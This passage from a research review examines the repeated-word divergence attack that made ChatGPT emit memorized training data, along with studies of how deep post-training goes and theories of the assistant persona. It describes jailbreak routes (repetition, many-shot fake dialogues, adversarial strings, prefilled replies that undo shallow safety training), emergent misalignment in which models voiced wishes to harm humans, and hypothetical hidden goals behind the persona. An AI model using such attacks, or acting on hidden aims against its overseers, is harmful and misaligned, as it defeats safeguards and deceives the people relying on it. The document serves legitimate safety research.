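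GPT-2 kept its normal sink in Fu's test, which is a harder problem for applying the account to ChatGPT. This is probably because GPT-2, like GPT-3, adds position information to each token's vector. If the 2023 ChatGPT model did so too, a long run of "poem" may not have triggered this circuit, in which case ChatGPT diverged for a different reason. OpenAI's later open model, gpt-oss, also kept its sink. Fu and colleagues attribute this to learned terms in its attention formula that work like extra sink tokens.

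### The missing step from a sink to memorized text

Even in LLaMA-2, the circuit doesn't account for every word. Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sink, and Yona and colleagues don't know why. The attack's effect on ChatGPT also varied greatly between words, but nobody has shown that words that create no sink also fail to cause divergence. The way the first layer marks a token was specific to LLaMA-2, so other models must reach the later steps somewhat differently. All four models are small by current standards.

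The biggest gap in the explanation is how divergence leads to copying. Yona and colleagues write that it remains unclear how sinks lead to the leakage of training data. The diverged text they print from LLaMA-1 doesn't look like the long copied passages from ChatGPT. In one response, the model moved from "poem" to the United States in the 19th century, then kept repeating the same few sentences about industrialization and population growth. A prompt that repeated "company" led to text about "a leading provider of innovative, high-quality, and cost-effective solutions". This could have come from many corporate websites, but a model could easily write it without copying any of them.

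Their one example with a known source comes from Pythia-12b, whose training data is public. After 50 repeats of "as", the output described how 3D printing starts with a digital model, which software then slices into thin layers. A website in the training data has a similar explanation, but the longest run they share is five words ("model is then sliced into"), far below the 50 tokens that Nasr and colleagues required to count text as memorized. Anyone explaining 3D printing would mention the same steps, so the example shows that Pythia diverged into sensible text that is at most a paraphrase of its training data.

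### Uncertainty just before memorized text

*Retracing the Past* approaches the problem from the other end, by measuring what happens just before memorized text appears. The measure is entropy, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Entropy is 0 bits if one token has a probability of 1, and 6 bits if the probability is split equally among 64 tokens.

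The researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base model 500 prompts to repeat a token, and it diverged in 78% of cases. Because Meta has not published LLaMA 2's training data, they searched public pretraining collections for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Only one response in 500 (0.2%) contained such a match. The same kind of prompt produced no exact matches in LLaMA 1 65B, the open model OLMo 7B, or three post-trained Llama models. This agrees with the earlier finding that open models often diverge but rarely copy training data.

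The paper shows the entropy for three of LLaMA 2's responses. One kept repeating "dictionary", and another went from "Debug" to meaningless text. The third began by repeating the euro sign and ended in Psalm 23, "The Lord is my shepherd". Entropy rose sharply before the psalm and stayed high for several tokens, whereas any rise in the other two responses was smaller or briefer.

With one exact match in 500 responses, there is very little data on what precedes copying after a repeated word. The averages that the researchers report come from other kinds of prompt:

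| Prompt | Average entropy just before memorized text | Average entropy in responses without memorized text |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 6.64 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Wikipedia snippets, after fine-tuning | 7.21 bits | 3.81 bits |

For random tokens, the difference is like choosing evenly among 100 tokens versus 69. For Wikipedia snippets, it is much larger, at 148 versus 14. But the first column uses the five tokens immediately before the copied passage, while the second uses the first five tokens of the response, so some of the difference could come from where the researchers measured.

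They don't consider high entropy sufficient for copying, because a model can be very uncertain and then write something that isn't memorized. For example, the 6.10 bits in the table comes from responses with no memorized text. They do suggest that high entropy is necessary, as memorized text did not seem to appear without it. This can't be true of memorized text in general, because a model given the true beginning of a passage can complete it without first being uncertain. The claim is more plausible for passages that appear without such a cue.

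Some evidence also suggests that uncertainty contributes to copying. When the researchers used prompts that made LLaMA 2 70B more uncertain, 22.2% of its responses contained an exact match, compared with 10.8% for random tokens. The two sets of prompts could differ in other ways that matter, but a rate about twice as high is hard to explain if uncertainty is irrelevant.

Once a memorized passage has started, a model can become very confident, though confidence varies between models. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) measured entropy over the last 50 tokens of memorized examples in two models. Both gave the correct text a high probability, but entropy was low in the larger model and higher in the smaller one.

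### Whether the two accounts fit together

The circuit and the entropy measurements can form one explanation. If a long run of "poem" works like the start of a document, many different texts could follow, so the next token is very uncertain. The model picks a beginning partly at random. If that beginning belongs to a memorized passage, the next tokens become predictable and the model writes out the rest. If not, it writes nonsense or ordinary prose. This would explain why copying is rare even when divergence is common, and why a model that has memorized more text copies more often.

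Nobody has tested this combined explanation. Yona and colleagues didn't measure entropy, and *Retracing the Past* doesn't report whether the sink neurons were active. The 2026 studies of repeated tokens and sinks measured vectors and attention, but not whether memorized text followed. Uncertainty also rises before memorized text when the prompt contains no repetition, so the circuit could be only one of several ways to raise it.

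The number of repeats is another difficulty. *Retracing the Past* shows prompts with 50 repeats and limited responses in its main tests to 512 new tokens. If the same limit applied to these prompts, LLaMA 2 70B's context never contained more than about 560 repeats of a one-token word, yet the model diverged in 78% of cases. The 7-billion-parameter version needed about 1,000 repeats to create a sink. The larger model may need fewer, or models may often stop repeating before the circuit has any effect.

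Repetition can also cause errors in other ways. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small post-trained models to count ten repeats of "apple". Three got it wrong. One of them answered 8 every time, even though Venkatesh could read the correct count from its internal vectors almost perfectly. A feed-forward block near the end of the model had replaced the right answer with the wrong one, and attention had not collapsed. Ten repeats are far too few to test an explanation of what happens after hundreds. But the result shows that a model can retain information that its output doesn't reflect, so a model that stops repeating "poem" may still have a trace of the instruction to continue.

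Researchers could test much of this by running the same repetition prompts on an open model with and without the repair to its sink neurons, recording both the entropy and any copied text. If the sink causes the uncertainty, the repair should remove the rise in entropy as well as the divergence. If entropy still rises and the model still diverges, the circuit is not the main cause. The experiment would need a model that copies more than LLaMA 2 does, since one exact match in 500 responses is too few to show whether the repair reduces copying.

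## Measurements of how deep post-training goes

If a long run of "poem" removes the influence of a model's instruction and chat template, its next output depends on how much post-training changed the model itself. Researchers have often called post-training superficial or shallow, but they have measured different things. Some have counted how many of a model's token choices it changes. Others have measured how much data it needs, how many weights it alters, or how many directions inside the model separate the assistant from other characters. A few have looked at what post-trained models write with almost no prompt, which is the closest match to a model that has lost its instructions.

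### Token choices

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an assistant answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions were words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an example where the answer was "Chihuahua", the base model also ranked that word first. The models differed most at the start of a reply and less as it went on.

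These figures overstate how alike the two models are. If every token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, ten in a row would match only about 8% of the time, so the two models would soon write different replies if each continued from its own text. The test also had the base model always continue from the assistant's words, and once a reply begins "Thank you for asking! The", it's fairly clear what kind of text should follow.

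So the result supports the view that post-training is shallow, but only when there is assistant text to continue, and there is hardly any after hundreds of copies of "poem". A better test for this attack would be to give both models the same long repetition and compare their next-token probabilities.

Lin and colleagues got base models to act as assistants without further training by giving them a system prompt and three example exchanges. In their evaluation, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat some post-trained models. Context alone can therefore produce much of the assistant persona, and a persona that came only from context would disappear if that context were removed.

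Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a similar pattern in how models refuse harmful requests. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the probabilities that the assistant and base versions assigned to harmful answers differed far more over the first few tokens than later. The base Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of test requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model can already continue a refusal, so post-training can make a model look safe just by making it begin its replies with one.

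"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" attributes safety training's concentration on the start of a reply to the training data. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that starts to comply and then refuses, and a model that always refuses at once gets little practice at recovering later. In the paper's experiments, adding examples of such recoveries extended the effect of safety training further into the reply.

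Later work confirms that the depth of post-training depends on the method, so although shallow results are common, they aren't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard preference-tuning method with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one.

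*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that even far into a reply, a model's internal state clearly signals whether the text is harmful. The signal is clearest when the researchers insert the tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn, and much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the reply. This suggests that the model retains what it learned in post-training but depends on the chat template to use it. If so, weakening the template's influence would seriously impair the model's ability to use that training.

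### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023, so figures from Llama 2 may not apply to current models. The best recent measurements are in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team. The team compared next-token probabilities from a 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5, and two versions of it that developers had trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and at most about 0.69.

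The divergence was close to zero at over 98% of positions for the version trained with SimpleRL, a conservative method, and at over 83% for the version trained with DAPO, which allows larger changes. On average, the largest changes were again near the start of the response, with a smaller rise at the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, throughout the response. Since it is usually the stage that first teaches a model to write as an assistant, the reinforcement learning figures alone would understate how much post-training changes a model.

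The team then tested how much the few changed tokens matter. They let one model write the answer but took tokens from the other wherever the two differed strongly. The results below are for problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition.

| Training method | Swap | Different tokens per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base model's answer | 38 | 8% | over 25% |
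| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained model's answer | 29 | 26% | about 8% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base model's answer | 280 | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained model's answer | 173 | 45% | about 8% |

A few dozen tokens accounted for the whole gain from SimpleRL. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, because one early token can alter the rest of the answer. The same could be true of a persona, although this experiment tested only maths.

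Even where the models differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three. This isn't true of every method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that encourages exploration. Tokens that the base model had given a probability below 0.001 became the trained model's first choice over ten times as often with this method as with others. A model trained this way would be further from its base model than the earlier studies suggest.

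### Data and weights

The best-known claim that post-training is shallow comes from *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023), which introduced the "superficial alignment hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which style of text to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 varied prompts with responses that were all in the style of a helpful assistant. A base model trained on these examples became a good conversational assistant.

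Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim on tasks with right and wrong answers. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems on a school maths test, and the maths version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses, it picked the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time. Researchers who relied on such comparisons would have concluded that the LIMA version was better at maths.

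The researchers also sorted the mistakes of models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving up to the full 7,500. These results support the hypothesis fairly well for style but poorly for skill. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also finds that the part of post-training it classes as superficial mostly affects how a response is organized, and that much of it affects the opening words.

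Whether 1,000 examples count as "few" depends on what they are compared with. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the number of examples with a number of bits. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

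C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so its length puts several kinds of evidence on one scale. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound. The researchers keep their programs short by using the model to compress the text in them.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on school maths. The base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. This is strong evidence that the ability was already in the base model. Reaching the best score found for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model took a much longer program, of about 5 million bits, while the post-trained version gained little from any program longer than 10,000 bits. Some of this difference may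 be due to the post-training data, which included training problems for the same test.

These results support the view that post-training is thin in one respect, since it adds little information compared with pretraining. But that small amount of information greatly changes what the model does by default, without help.

Studies of the weights lead to a similar conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% is still 350 million. The changes were also nearly "full-rank", meaning that within each table of weights they pointed in almost as many independent directions as the table allows.

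Some of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps so few digits that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight can vanish, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates the pattern without causing it, because reinforcement learning favours some weights over others. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of changed weights grows as training continues, so a figure from a short run may not apply to a long one.

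The most extreme result is in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), where changes that often took up less than a kilobyte came close to the performance of full training on some tasks, though only with reinforcement learning on large models. Even a change this small can keep its effect through a long prompt, because the model applies its weights to every token, whatever the prompt contains. In LLaMA-2, repairing a single sink neuron was enough to change what the model wrote after a long repetition.

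For a washed-out prompt, the amount of data and the number of changed weights support neither side. The contexts that the training covered matter more. Assistant examples normally begin with the chat template, so they directly train the model's behaviour only after a template. Any effect on other contexts is a side effect that researchers have to measure separately.

### Directions inside the model

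In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the persona in a model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes text. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including consultants, pirates and ghosts, and answered 240 questions under five descriptions of each role. The researchers averaged the activations from the responses that fitted the role to get vectors for the different characters, then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most.

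The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, consultants and similar roles at one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the way along the range from the evaluators' end, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions. The researchers defined an "Assistant Axis" as the default assistant's average activation minus the average for the other roles, and this axis was almost the same as the main direction.

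To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations while the models wrote. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim to be someone else. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its real name, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

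The axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers ran Gemma's base model on the post-trained model's responses, they found nearly identical directions. They also added the axis from post-trained Gemma and Llama models to the matching base models as these completed sentences such as "My job is to". The base models then described helpful professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious callings less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant persona draws mainly on helpful human characters from the pretraining data, and that post-training adds features such as being an AI.

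This supports the view that post-training is thin, in that it appears to select and modify an existing kind of character instead of building a new one. But the axis captures only part of the persona. The directions that separated the roles explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and the researchers expect that some of the persona is in the weights without showing up as a direction.

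Lu and colleagues also measured how firmly models stay at the assistant end. They had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant end when discussing code or editing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. A model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variation, so a model that had moved away could also return to the assistant end. For example, after Qwen had taken on the role of a corrupt information broker, a series of practical questions brought it back into the assistant's range.

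To limit this movement, the researchers set a minimum for how far the activations could lie towards the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the minimum. The formula changes h only if its position is below τ, in which case it raises the position to τ without changing anything else about h. The researchers applied this in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

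They tested it on prompts that assign the model a harmful character. Without the limit, these prompts produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions asked directly. The limit reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four standard benchmarks. Given those starting rates, more than a quarter of the responses would still be harmful. In several long conversations, the limit also kept the models from encouraging a user's delusions or isolation.

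The conclusion that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona fits this evidence well, at least for these models, none of which was a frontier model or used extended reasoning in the tests. Since the latest text strongly influences a model's position, a context that is almost entirely "poem" should do little to keep it at the assistant end. That is only an inference, because the tested conversations always had a chat template and real messages. Applying the limit during a repeated-word attack would be a good test. If the model still wrote web pages, its position on the axis would not be what normally prevents this.

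A follow-up study, *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found deeper effects of post-training in Gemma 3 4B. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. The study compared the default assistant, four assigned roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and characters in stories the model wrote. Strengthening some features brought assistant behaviour into the roles and stories. In a late layer, these features were about a third as active in role-play as in the default assistant, and inactive in stories.

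So a model playing a janitor is still partly the assistant, while a model writing a character in a story is not. If that is right, changing the character doesn't remove everything that post-training added. But the late-layer result rests on only two features in a small model. Role-play also takes place inside a chat template. A model that has lost the template may be more like one writing a story, where the study found no assistant features beyond the early layer.

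### Text written without a prompt

The most direct way to find out how post-training affected a model's default output is to prompt it with almost nothing and see what it writes. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) did this with 16 open models, generating 16,000 samples from each. They left out the chat template and gave each model only a short, neutral opening, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark.

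Subjects varied by model family. OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%. The two subjects together made up 22.7% of Qwen's samples and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama wrote more literature (9.1%) and psychology (7.6%), and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Much of gpt-oss's programming text was at the level of competitions or job interviews. One sample contains an attempt to recall a contest problem, followed by a possible method and a new start with "Alternatively", which reads more like a reasoning model's working notes than a finished web page.

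Reinforcement learning on maths and code may have changed what gpt-oss writes by default, but its pretraining could also be the cause. OpenAI says it focused the pretraining data on science, engineering and coding, which could account for the subjects gpt-oss writes about, though perhaps less easily for the style. Kwon and Zou can't separate the two causes because they compare different model families rather than a base model with its own post-trained version. Some of their openings also invite step-by-step reasoning, such as "Let's break this down." OpenAI never released a base version of gpt-oss, though VentureBeat describes work by the researcher Jack Morris that undoes much of the smaller model's post-training and makes it write more like a base model.

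The samples depended heavily on the chat template. When Kwon and Zou put the same openings inside a template, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted. Without it, they wrote stories, sermons, exam questions and code. Some traces of the assistant remained, particularly in Qwen, which sometimes got stuck repeating phrases such as "let me know". These results support the view that the assistant's conversational manner is only a shallow change, but they leave open whether post-training changed the subjects the models write about.

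Better evidence of a changed default comes from models with public post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* describes giving OLMo 2 13B only the part of its chat template that precedes the user's message. The model then wrote both a user's question and an answer. Many of these pairs were close to examples from its post-training data, sometimes with only the numbers changed.

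The researchers measured closeness with a separate model that turns each text into a vector, so that two texts with similar meanings score near 1. They counted a sample as memorized if it scored at least 0.95 against some post-training example. Ordinary string matching found almost none of these near-copies. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It did roughly as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, but was clearly worse at following precise instructions.

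The same method worked on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a Qwen base model. The model consistently wrote a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and some of the questions matched its training problems word for word. This is surprising because the training rewarded the model for correct answers, not for reproducing the questions. During training, the probability of the model writing some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

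These results support the view that post-training goes deep, since it left specific material in the weights that the model produces without being asked. But the researchers still supplied the start of the template, which would be missing if repetition had washed out the prompt. In a smaller comparison closer to that condition, they generated 1,000 samples from OLMo 2 after only the end-of-text token, which Nasr and colleagues think a long repetition imitates. On average, the closest post-training example scored 0.857, compared with 0.892 when the marker for a user's turn followed the token.

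A score of 0.857 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The comparison picks the best match from a very large set of examples, so an ordinary web page might also score well. Samples that OLMo 2's base model generates after the same token would provide a baseline. If they scored much lower, that would mean post-training had changed what the model writes after a reset.

One reason to expect such a change in OLMo 2 in particular is that its chat template begins with the end-of-text token. The token therefore comes before conversations in post-training, whereas in pretraining it came before documents of every kind. A reset in this model could thus lead to a new conversation instead of a new web page. It is unknown whether this applies to the 2023 ChatGPT model.

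If repeated-word attacks also make ChatGPT emit post-training examples, the 2023 experiment could have missed them. Nasr and colleagues searched for matches in public text, which would not have contained OpenAI's private examples, so their method could not have recognized them.

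## What the collapse says about the assistant persona: the competing readings

When ChatGPT drifts from "poem" into book reviews and software licences, it is tempting to conclude that its helpful manner was a thin cover all along. That picture was in circulation before anyone noticed the attack. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Janus Simulators*, wrote that ChatGPT was no more advanced than its predecessors, but that it "more effectively covers up the alien nature of their shared architecture". Applied to the repeated-word attack, the argument runs like this:

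1. A long repetition makes the assistant persona disappear.
2. The text that then appears is what the base model would have written.
3. So the persona is a thin layer, and the base model underneath is the real one.

Parts of this argument appear in the research literature. Nasr and colleagues introduced their attack as a way to make ChatGPT "fall back to its original language modeling objective". But they were describing what an attack would need to do, and they only hoped the output would then resemble the pretraining data. Their experiment showed that some of it did.

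### Whether losing the persona causes the failure

Base models, which have no assistant persona to lose, also fail to keep repeating a word. LLaMA 7B diverged, as did the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base model in 78% of cases. Something other than losing a persona must therefore end the repetition in these models. The same thing may end it in ChatGPT, in which case the persona disappears as a side effect.

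If a thin persona were the cause, heavier post-training should make divergence rarer. In Google's tests, however, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models diverged more often than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is weak evidence against the thin-persona explanation, because Google hasn't published how much post-training each model received and the models differ in other ways.

It's also unclear how often the persona disappears. Users and engineers have recorded a few replies that still sounded like an assistant after long repetitions, but nobody has counted them.

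### Whether the new text is base-model text

OpenAI never released ChatGPT's base model, so nobody outside the company can compare its output with ChatGPT's. The copied passages show that pretraining text survived in the weights, but they made up only about 3% of the output. The other 97% came from weights that post-training had changed, and a base model can write nearly anything, so almost any text could resemble base-model output.

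In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report that, in their experience, post-trained models and their base versions usually write very similar text outside a conversation. All three work at Anthropic, which can compare its Claude models with their base versions. For example, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat template. The model treated the request as a string inside a programming notebook and went on to write the notebook's metadata.

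But they also found exceptions. In one experiment, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means a harmless probability problem, one of the model's favourite tasks, and tails means helping to poison a city's water. The text stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's message instead of replying to it. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 versions, which used five liked and five disliked tasks and swapped which side of the coin went with which. The base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

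In another test with no chat template, the researchers started a list of instructions for making a biological weapon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time.

The two experiments show that post-training can affect text that isn't in the assistant's voice, sometimes in ways a reader would never notice, as when a user's message ends in "heads". The researchers found the difference only by comparing probabilities with the base model's, and nobody has made that comparison for ChatGPT's diverged text. Neither experiment involved a long repetition, so they don't show what ChatGPT was doing when it wrote book reviews. The second premise is therefore an assumption, though it could be roughly true.

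### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model could lose its character when the cues for it are gone and still have more than a shallow character when they are present. Someone fluent in Japanese may not speak it in a room where nobody else does, and this tells you nothing about how good their Japanese is. A model normally gets its cues from the chat template and the conversation. If hundreds of copies of "poem" weaken these cues until they have almost no effect, the attack shows how the model behaves without them.

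A defender of the argument could reply that a trustworthy persona should hold up under strange input, which is a reasonable thing to want from a product. But a model that fails this test is unreliable under certain conditions, and its ordinary behaviour could still be very stable. Most of the evidence that post-training only loosely holds a model to its persona comes from other experiments, such as those that tracked the Assistant Axis through real conversations, where the persona's cues were in place.

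The collapse supports the claim that the persona depends on context. This dependence is a real weakness, but the claim is much narrower than saying the persona is "thin", a word researchers have used for at least four different measurements.

The last part of the conclusion, that the base model is the "real" one, needs a separate argument. The same weights produce the assistant's replies and the diverged text in the same way, and it's hard to see why the rarer output should count as more real.

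### The simulator and role-play views

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chat assistant as a text predictor playing a part, and they reject the idea that it has a real voice. A hidden prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. They borrow a second, more precise picture from a September 2022 essay by a writer called Janus, in which the model is a simulator that can produce any number of characters without being tied to any one of them.

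Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their view of the assistant's character with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game settles on an object before the first question, but a chat assistant that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. It produces answers that are consistent with the earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the assistant's character works the same way. At any point, a range of characters fits the text so far, and each new line narrows the range.

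"Role play with large language models" argues that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an assistant to break its rules, expose the base model's true nature only in the sense that they show it can produce unpleasant characters. The paper denies that they reveal an entity with its own agenda, because "it is role-play all the way down". If this is right, the collapse can't uncover the model's real voice, because none of its voices is more real than the others.

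The view also explains some of what ChatGPT wrote. As a conversation goes on, new text can extend or overwrite the brief description at the start, and the role the model plays changes with it. When most of the visible text is the word "book", a blog about novels is a plausible continuation.

However, the role-play view doesn't easily explain why the repetition stops. Shanahan and colleagues emphasize a language model's ability to "carry on in the same vein", which after 250 copies of "poem" means writing "poem" again. Real documents do eventually stop repeating a word, but they do so whether the word is one token or two, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would repeat two-token words thousands of times. The number of tokens in a word shouldn't matter to a good simulation. So the simulation itself seems to go wrong at this point, and the role-play view needs some other explanation of why.

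The simulator metaphor may also not apply to ChatGPT. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, and they call the effect of fine-tuning on the metaphor "unclear". They add that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues build on the simulator view but give post-training a bigger role. In their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution of characters drawn from real people, fiction and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one region of this distribution, which they call the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, describes the result as "still an enacted human-like persona, just a more tailored one".

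They treat each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Written as Bayes' rule, the idea is

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, x is a prompt and y is the response that the model learns to give. A hypothesis gains weight if it makes the response more likely than the other hypotheses do. If a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as an honest one to slip a security hole into someone's code, a single example of the Assistant doing this multiplies the odds that it is malicious rather than honest by 20.

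This view explains a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations. This change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was much the same, but writing it on request is no evidence of malice. The difference would be hard to explain if the Assistant were only a style of writing. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the view, in which post-training only updates a distribution in this way, is too strong for the evidence.

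The same rule applies to text in the conversation. Some jailbreaks fill the prompt with made-up dialogues in which the assistant agrees to everything, and the model then agrees too. In this theory, the dialogues are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies. But a thousand copies of "poem" are no evidence against a helpful assistant, because a user asked for them and an obedient assistant would have written them. If the model were only updating its idea of the character, it should keep responding as a helpful assistant.

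Marks and colleagues discuss this attack in an appendix on breaking character. They write that a helpful person wouldn't respond this way, and that the persona seems to be "breaking down" while the model goes back to writing plausible text in other voices. Their second example involves no repetition. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python. Programmers use such a placeholder to mark where a user's text will go, so the model apparently treated the conversation as part of a script and continued it.

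The two cases look alike but seem to have different causes. It is reasonable to guess from a placeholder that the document is code, but several hundred repetitions of "poem" don't suggest a software licence.

Elsewhere Marks and colleagues describe strings of odd characters, found by automated search, that make a model comply with harmful requests. They think these strings exploit "bugs" in the model, which still plays the Assistant but does it badly, much as a character might behave differently if the story's author were drunk. Repeated words could belong in this group instead. If so, the diverged text should read like a garbled assistant more often than like a web page. The published ChatGPT transcript reads more like a web page, which supports their decision to put repeated words in a different group, though it is only one transcript.

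The theory in *The Persona Selection Model* can accommodate the attack too easily. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that models always stay in character, that there is a single consistent Assistant, or that the Assistant explains everything a model does. So the collapse can't refute the theory, and the theory doesn't predict which inputs will cause a collapse. Its practical advice is to ask what the Assistant would do, which gives the wrong answer when the repeated word is a single token.

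### Whether anything lies behind the character

The argument from collapse often comes with a picture of a monster wearing a mask. Marks and colleagues take this picture seriously as one end of a range of views. The monster is the "shoggoth", an alien creature that stands for a model with its own goals, which plays the Assistant only because this suits it. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims at all.

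Other readings fall in between. A model might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to present, and that mechanism could serve a goal that none of the characters has. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. Alternatively, a second human-like character might be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. An unfaithful actor could use the part for his own purposes, for instance by having Hamlet call for higher pay for actors.

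If a long repetition removes the mask, the diverged text should be evidence about what was behind it. ChatGPT wrote copyright notices, lists of countries and reviews of young-adult novels, but nothing that looked like the pursuit of a goal. Similarly, in text outside conversations, Marks and colleagues usually see no more sign of coherent goals in post-trained models than in base models. They count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

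This is only mild evidence when it comes from the attack, because a fault that disables the Assistant could also disable a hidden agent, since both would run on the same weights. The coin-flip result also shows that a preference can affect a model's text without being visible in it. Marks and colleagues list several explanations of that result. The model itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which things turn out as the Assistant would like. They don't think current evidence can show which is right.

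### The three-layer model

*A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (Kulveit, 2024) divides a trained assistant into three layers that can override one another. The surface layer holds near-automatic responses, such as stock refusals. The character layer, below it, is a stable pattern of traits and intentions. The predictive ground layer, at the bottom, models everything in the training text and has no values in the way that a character does. Kulveit wrote the post with the help of a Claude model and based it mainly on long experience of talking to such models.

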